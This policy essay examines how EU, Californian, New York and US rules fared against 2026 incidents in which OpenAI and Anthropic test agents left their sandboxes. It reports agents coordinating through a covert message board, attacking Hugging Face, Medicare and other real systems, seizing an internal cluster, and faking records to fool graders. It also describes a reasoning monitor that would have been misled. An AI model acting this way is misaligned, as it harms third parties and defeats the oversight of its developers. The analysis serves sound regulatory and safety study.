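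Rules for everyday uses of AI did contribute legal powers, which are harder to create quickly than a team of testers. Supporters of rules for models could add them to a bill that already had definitions and fines, and privacy authorities had years of experience questioning the same companies. Without that bill and that experience, the AI Office might have resembled the British institute, which is better able to examine models than to stop them.

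So far, the two kinds of capacity exist together only in Brussels, in two teams with a total of 72 people. A country that passes rules on credit scores will probably not develop such a team for a long time unless it also pays for people who can test the models.

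## What happened when the rules met autonomous agents in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Twelve days later, the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine model developers. More cases came out over the next two months. Together, these cases are the closest there has been to a real-world test of the rules, because the agents worked unsupervised for hours or days and entered systems nobody had meant them to access.

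### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software inside a sealed environment and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

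The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and use it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many already had a way to produce the flag, but in their reasoning they assumed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

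OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, the security team began dealing with an outage the agents had caused. It rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading that response did not know about the board or what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. An automatic alert led staff to the activity on 19 July. By then the agents had left Hugging Face and gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

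Much of this is public because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand full records of what agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the warning signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any important removals. METR admits that, while drafting, it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, a concern that an authority with the power to demand records would not have.

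### Claude models in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each one, a Claude model was given a fictional target to hack and told in its prompt that there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the access open, and the models attacked real organisations.

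Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which fifteen real systems installed in about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the activity.

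At first Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers called this biased reasoning and recklessness. They found no attempt by the model to hide anything or to work with other agents. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe.

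An official who read only the July account would have concluded that Anthropic needed better network settings. A duty to report quickly is therefore much more useful if the company must also report again after it has had time to investigate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for follow-up reports.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million and Claude to review those, and found nothing else as serious. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of its reading, though it describes them as often unreliable, and it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A public authority that wanted to check either company's conclusions would need similar tools and a budget to run them.

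Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had similarly taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

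### The cases that took months to come out

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within two days of the alert. It was much slower with three other cases.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

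A week later, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

The most politically damaging case was in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent got around access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and obtained "public and non-public files", in the words of iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The government did not hear about it until September. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month, he said nobody was believed to have lost personal information "at this stage", according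 to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Incident | When agents acted | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude incident | January | September | Anthropic |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Spring | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| RubyGems | May | 11 September | Outside researchers |
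| Medicare portal | June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 10–12 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

Regulators do not appear in the last column. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, complained about the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. The Hugging Face case is the only one of these in which the victim is known to have found the attack and made it public before the developer did.

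The table cannot show how common these incidents are, because it includes only those that somebody looked for and then published. Anthropic appears twice because it searched for such incidents. A developer that never checks its old test records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than either company.

### When must a company report?

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

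- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is based on the damage an AI system does. That was a natural choice for a law modelled on product safety, where inspectors want reports of products that have caused harm. It suits agents badly, because 17,000 posts on a neglected website harm almost nobody but are still good evidence that a developer has lost track of what its agents are doing.

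OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report the German wiki incident, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. That inference is probably right, but a narrow interpretation could still be lawful. If the RubyGems agents did only what OpenAI says they did, no item on the list clearly covers their actions.

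An earlier article, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), said that OpenAI had reported the wiki case. Euractiv's later account is more convincing because it distinguishes the three cases and cites the Commission on the missing RubyGems report. Hennis's legal analysis is still useful. He points out that the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, also covers "near misses", a term that the Act never uses. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, but the company has to report only serious incidents to the AI Office. The regulator therefore does not receive the company's records of near misses, which are more informative.

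The code also gives a signatory five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so if that deadline applied, a report was due by 25 July. The Commission received a report but, Hennis notes, would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether this report, the only formal one known from these cases, was on time.

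Publicity seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the legal duty did. In mid-September it introduced an internal framework for faster reporting and published more cases. The company still decides which cases to disclose, but by 16 October it had disclosed 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### The AI Office asks its first questions

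Europe said little at first about the Hugging Face attack. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response "has been silence". But the AI Office had no power to compel an answer in July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation on how the Commission evaluates models, appoints outside experts and runs cases that may end in fines did not take effect until 10 August.

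In an interview, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the office's August requests for information but did not name the companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

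More details of the requests became public in October. On the 9th, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission says the experts also discussed self-improving AI systems and how well people can still monitor models. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

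On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already given the office documents voluntarily, but officials judged these insufficient. This is modest evidence that the new powers are useful. Before August, the office had to accept whatever a company chose to send, but a company now risks a fine if it withholds information or sends something misleading.

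Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisation based in the EU.

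### Does the AI Act reach a company's own tests?

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The Hugging Face and Claude incidents all arose in tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. For this reason, lawyers who spoke to the press in October doubted that the Act could apply to either company.

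The Commission will probably answer that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Act gives this argument some support. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A developer must also notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training is finished. These duties imply that the Act covers models before they go on sale.

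Which model took part may therefore matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset. A test is harder to describe as pre-release research if the company was already selling the model when the test went wrong. The case for applying the Act is weakest for OpenAI's internal model, since the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market.

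The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. Neither company testing the agents set out to run such a trial, though the agents ended up attacking real companies. A court would have to stretch the exception to cover an escape.

The Act is probably better read as covering a developer's precautions, including those during tests, for a model it sells or plans to sell, but not for a model it keeps for research. That reading would give the Commission a case, though a narrower one than the headlines suggest. It would also leave a large gap, because developers usually test their strongest systems internally for some time before anyone else can use them.

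The incidents also happened before the Commission could enforce the duties, so the companies may argue that it cannot fine them for what they did in July. If the Commission opens a case, it has good reason to prepare slowly, because Italy's privacy authority won quick changes from OpenAI but then lost its fine over jurisdiction.

### Australia, California and Congress

Australia's government responded with diplomacy first. Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose it (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* reports that Albanese ordered a forensic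 investigation.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays within the government as well as at OpenAI. A reporting duty would have specified whom OpenAI had to contact and by when, and might also have specified what the officials who received the message should do with it. By November the government was planning tougher AI rules, according to the same magazine's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

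On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Under the long-established legal principle of foreseeability, someone who should have expected a harm may be liable for failing to prevent it. The principle doesn't depend on a product being sold, so OpenAI cannot rely here on the European argument that the model was never on sale.

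OpenAI's own report will probably help the state. It records that staff saw the message board in late May, and it records a known route that agents had used to gain extra access by late June. It also shows that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. OpenAI can reply that it measured the cheating only afterwards, with monitors improved by hindsight, and that the people running the July tests did not know what colleagues had seen in May. A court may have to decide how much a company should know about its own agents' behaviour, a question no European or American authority has yet answered.

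The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, with a limit like the EU's. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, to mislead the grader they expected. Whether that meets the definition is debatable, and a company deciding for itself has an obvious incentive to conclude that it does not.

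US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web reports that the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. This is a sensible minimum, and a law like this would still make sense for much more capable systems.

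An off switch would have done little in July. OpenAI seems to have had a working one, since it began stopping the test runs on the day its alert went off, but it did not know that it needed to use it. The attack on Hugging Face had wound down about a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The later break-in at OpenAI suggests that the bill would be worth amending to protect the switch from agents, since agents with full control of a company's computers might be able to disable it. Like a recall, a switch could not reach copies of a model whose weights are public.

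### How the five groups of requirements fared

The incidents touched the five groups of requirements very unevenly.

| Requirements | What they did in these cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | OpenAI reported one incident to the AI Office, which later demanded information from both companies | Applied, but enforcement powers came too late for the incidents |
| Explanation | These rights need a decision about a person, and the agents made none | Did not apply |
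| Privacy | The GDPR covers personal data that an agent copies, if the victim or the data falls under EU law | Could apply to some cases |
| Human intervention | Article 22 concerns decisions about people, and Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Did not apply |
| Limits on exploitation | Rules on working conditions and energy had no bearing; EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August | Mostly did not apply; whistleblower protection came too late |

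Privacy law was more relevant than the table suggests. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. If those users were in Europe and the company was subject to the GDPR, it had to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deadline applies to the victim, which learned of the attack from Anthropic. The rule gives regulators a second way to hear about a rogue agent, but only if the victim notices the breach or is told about it. The rule would not have covered the Medicare files if, as Albanese believed, they contained no personal information.

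The law did not cover human oversight of the agents, and that oversight also failed in practice. No one approved the agents' individual actions, and with 1,200 agents no one could have. Staff with the authority to shut down the tests stopped the agents after an automatic alert about unusual use of credentials. Article 14 would require something close to this arrangement if it applied, although OpenAI's alert came eleven days after the agents rebuilt their message board.

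In late May, some OpenAI employees saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. If one of them had wanted to tell the AI Office that month, the EU's whistleblower protection would not have covered them, because it took effect more than two months later. Nothing public suggests that any of them wanted to go to a regulator, and the problem may simply have been that nobody passed the observation to the right colleague.

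Officials could use only the rules addressed to the developer. The result might be different for the lender's agent, which refuses applicants as part of its job and could also break into an employer's database to check their salaries. The applicants would have the right to an explanation and a human review, but the employer would depend on the developer or the lender to disclose the break-in.

Incidents at two companies over a few months are limited evidence for judging a legal system. They also involved unusual tests, in which developers had told models to hack and had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. No authority has yet reached a decision in any of the cases. If the Commission opens an investigation and the companies challenge it, the EU's judges may have to decide whether the AI Act covers an agent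 that escapes from a test.

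## What would stronger systems require that these rules leave out?

Keeping stronger systems under control would take six functions that the five groups of requirements do not supply:

- Someone has to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. An audit of a hiring tool would give the same result whether or not the model behind it could help somebody make a chemical weapon.
- Controls have to cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.
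- Developers have to protect their model weights. A thief who copies them has the whole model without its maker's monitoring, and no recall can reach the copy.
- A public authority has to be able to delay or stop development. Without one, a company that finds an alarming ability halfway through training decides alone whether to continue, knowing that its competitors may not stop.
- Emergency response has to work within hours. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in late May, but the company did not stop the agents until July.
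- Governments need agreements with one another, because a developer under strict rules may move abroad or fall behind one that has no such rules.

Europe, California and New York have passed separate rules for the most capable models, which supply parts of several of these functions.

### What the EU's threshold measures

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and another 2 trillion tokens would put it over.

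The threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. But it measures the computation used in training, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer apply to a model with that ability. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let developers use enough computation to push quite ordinary models over the threshold.

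The count also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works. If a company let its agent reason ten times as long about each task, the agent might do much better, but the model's legal class would not change.

The Commission can change the threshold, add a model that falls below it to the systemic-risk class, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it does not belong in that class. These powers could correct most classification errors if officials know the model exists and have tested it.

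### The systemic-risk duties and the code

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. A company that signs the safety chapter describes in advance which abilities would put a model in a higher risk tier and what safeguards each tier needs. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, and it promises not to go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable.

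That promise comes close to supplying the missing power to stop a model, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute the decision and later restrict the model, but no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, so it had to meet the Act's duties but not the code's more precise commitments.

The code's minimum security standard for model weights includes protection against criminals and the company's own staff. Bengio and colleagues want exceptionally capable models to be secure against a foreign state's hackers. The difference matters because intelligence services have the most skill at stealing such a model and probably the most interest in doing so.

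The Act's largest gap concerns models that never go on sale, because it is disputed how far its duties apply to a developer's own tests.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 deals with internal models more directly. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. These companies must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

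New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
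| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover (whichever is higher) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

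The two American laws mainly require companies to write down what they intend to do and then do it, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin, and the leading companies earn many times that revenue.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that clause during negotiations, and it was the only one that would have forbidden a release.

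The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord covers training as well as release, which the AI Act does not clearly do. But it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

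A binding federal law may now have a better chance of passing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want an AI bill and will control both chambers of Congress from January, though the White House may resist.

### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

Bengio and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer. Before taking a risky step, the developer would have to present a structured argument, called a "safety case", that the model will stay within limits set by the government, and support it with evidence that others can test. Officials and outside auditors would examine the case and run their own tests. The developer would be liable if its claims later proved false.

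They favor this arrangement because governments may not be able to build enough expertise quickly, while developers already know their own systems. They also think people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on safety cases, since the developer of a weak model could easily show that it is safe. The requirements would tighten automatically when models reached particular abilities, so legislators would not have to predict when that would happen. For the most capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict autonomy in important social roles, and halt work until protections exist. They also want large companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

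The plan depends on tests that can support a safety case. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes one method. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 5 of 50 succeed alone and 15 of 50 succeed with the model, the model has tripled the success rate.

Such a test can reveal a danger much more easily than it can rule one out. Suppose a company runs 300 trials and sees no harmful behaviour. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 300, or 1 per cent. If customers use the model a million times in similar conditions, there could be up to 10,000 harmful cases. The result is even less reliable if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues therefore want large safety margins wherever a decision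 depends on a model lacking some ability.

Companies have often justified a release partly by showing that a model fails at tasks a dangerous system would need to perform. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, argues that models now pass so many of these tests that companies can no longer rely on poor scores for reassurance. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Such tests would measure higher levels of ability, but a company whose model can do the dangerous task would still need to show that its safeguards prevent the model from doing it, and that safety case is much harder to write. An honest regulator might have to reject every safety case for some time, so a legislature that requires them should expect the requirement to stop development at some point and decide in advance whether it will accept that.

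### Safeguards that do not fail together

The legal scholar Noam Kolt proposed a broader approach in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A "black swan" is a rare event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt found three gaps in the European and American proposals of the time: general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to whole institutions. The final AI Act partly closed the first and third gaps by adding duties for general-purpose models and systemic risk.

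Kolt calls the remedy "algorithmic preparedness" and sets out five principles for it. Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use a variety of measures, choose ones that can expand with the technology, keep experimenting, and give more weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis.

Kolt's advice on diversity is the most useful here, because it calls for measures whose failures are uncorrelated. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If both depend on the same false statement by the developer, they still miss 10 per cent. The EU's risk assessments, model reports and incident reports all begin with what the developer discloses, so they could easily fail together. Whistleblowers, electricity records and victims' own breach reports are weaker sources in most respects, but they do not rely on the developer's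 honesty.

Giving worst cases more weight is harder to apply, because a regulator with no reliable estimate of a catastrophe's probability could use this principle to justify almost any cost. Loi and colleagues made a similar objection to ranking extinction alongside present harms. Kolt's principles also leave open who should hold which power, so they are more useful for checking a plan than for writing one.

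### Adapting to models that nobody can contain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, argues that controlling which models people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of capable developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends supplementing these controls with measures that reduce the damage from a given ability once it has spread.

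These measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In an AI-assisted attack on a water company, for example, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, secure software might keep the attacker out, and manual valves and backup supplies might limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeatedly identify risks, respond to them and check whether the responses worked. Much of this work falls to hospitals, banks and election officials, who may have no contact with an AI regulator.

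Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the 2023 reply to the statement on extinction, and he and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think this gives society time to adapt, and that policy should aim at resilience. They oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few companies, because the restriction would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those companies and vulnerable to their failures.

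Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is often not a property of the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so the email filter and the bank are better placed than the model to stop the fraud. They support incident reporting and whistleblower protection because these help whether AI develops slowly or fast.

The 2026 incidents give each side some support. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems, which is a success for ordinary defence, but at least two of the organisations that Claude models attacked did not notice the attacks. The attackers were test agents inside the developers' own laboratories, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy did not protect anyone.

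The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can keep up and whether society can recover from the worst failures. Bengio and colleagues expect capable systems eventually to get around human-built defences, and think defensive AI will help only after researchers learn to make it trustworthy. If they are right, resilience gives society more time but cannot replace control. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, a licensing system could do lasting damage to competition for little benefit. Better defences are worth funding in either case, because they need no new theory of AI and would also help against models whose weights have been stolen or openly published.

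### The laboratories propose a limit

In November 2026, the leading companies began to propose limits on themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

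OpenAI backs perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

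Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

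Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks very weak, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and trying to bring out hidden abilities.

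Larsen and colleagues are more worried that, while the limit holds, developers would keep finding better training methods without using them. If methods improved 2.5-fold in a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a company that broke a one-year limit could immediately train as though it had 2.5 times as many chips. Someone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues also think further training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design better systems despite the limit.

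They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve the standard later. They consider a number less open to manipulation than a company's own safety case, which is a difficulty for Bengio and colleagues' plan. A numerical limit could determine when a company needs a safety case, and the safety case could cover the abilities that the limit doesn't capture.

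Neither proposal solves the problem of enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Larsen and colleagues want a "reasonable third party" to judge. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also need government approval to be safe from competition law.

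In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) asks for legislation and outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

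In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leading company could benefit from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind it. This does not make the proposals wrong, and OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September at real cost to its business. But the possible conflict of interest is a good reason to have a public body set the limits and check compliance.

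### Which functions need new powers?

Existing institutions could take on more of this work than the length of the list suggests. In most cases they lack a particular power.

| Function | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The AI Office's power to evaluate models; Britain's testers | A right to test every frontier model before it goes on sale |
| Internal models | SB 53's risk summaries; outside evaluators at some companies | A clear duty that begins during development, with inspection |
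| Protection of weights | National cybersecurity agencies | A required standard against foreign states |
| Delay or stop | The AI Office's power to restrict or withdraw a model | Authority over training and internal use |
| Emergency response | Teams that handle cyberattacks | AI specialists on call, and power to cut off computing |
| Agreement between states | A planned hotline between the United States and China | Common limits and a way to verify them |

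Testing AI systems and protecting their weights require the fewest new institutions. Cybersecurity agencies already help defence companies guard secrets from foreign intelligence services. They could set a security standard for AI developers and check whether developers meet it by trying to break in. The main obstacle to testing is access. Britain has skilled testers, but companies can turn them away.

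Internal models are harder to scrutinize because much of the evidence is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions. A public inspector with a duty of confidentiality would add to private evaluation, because they could see the same evidence and act on it without publishing it. Even with access, both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

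A legislature could begin by requiring every frontier developer to report a few standard measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. With these figures, officials could see when a developer began to hand its research over to AI, though they would still need inspectors to check the figures.

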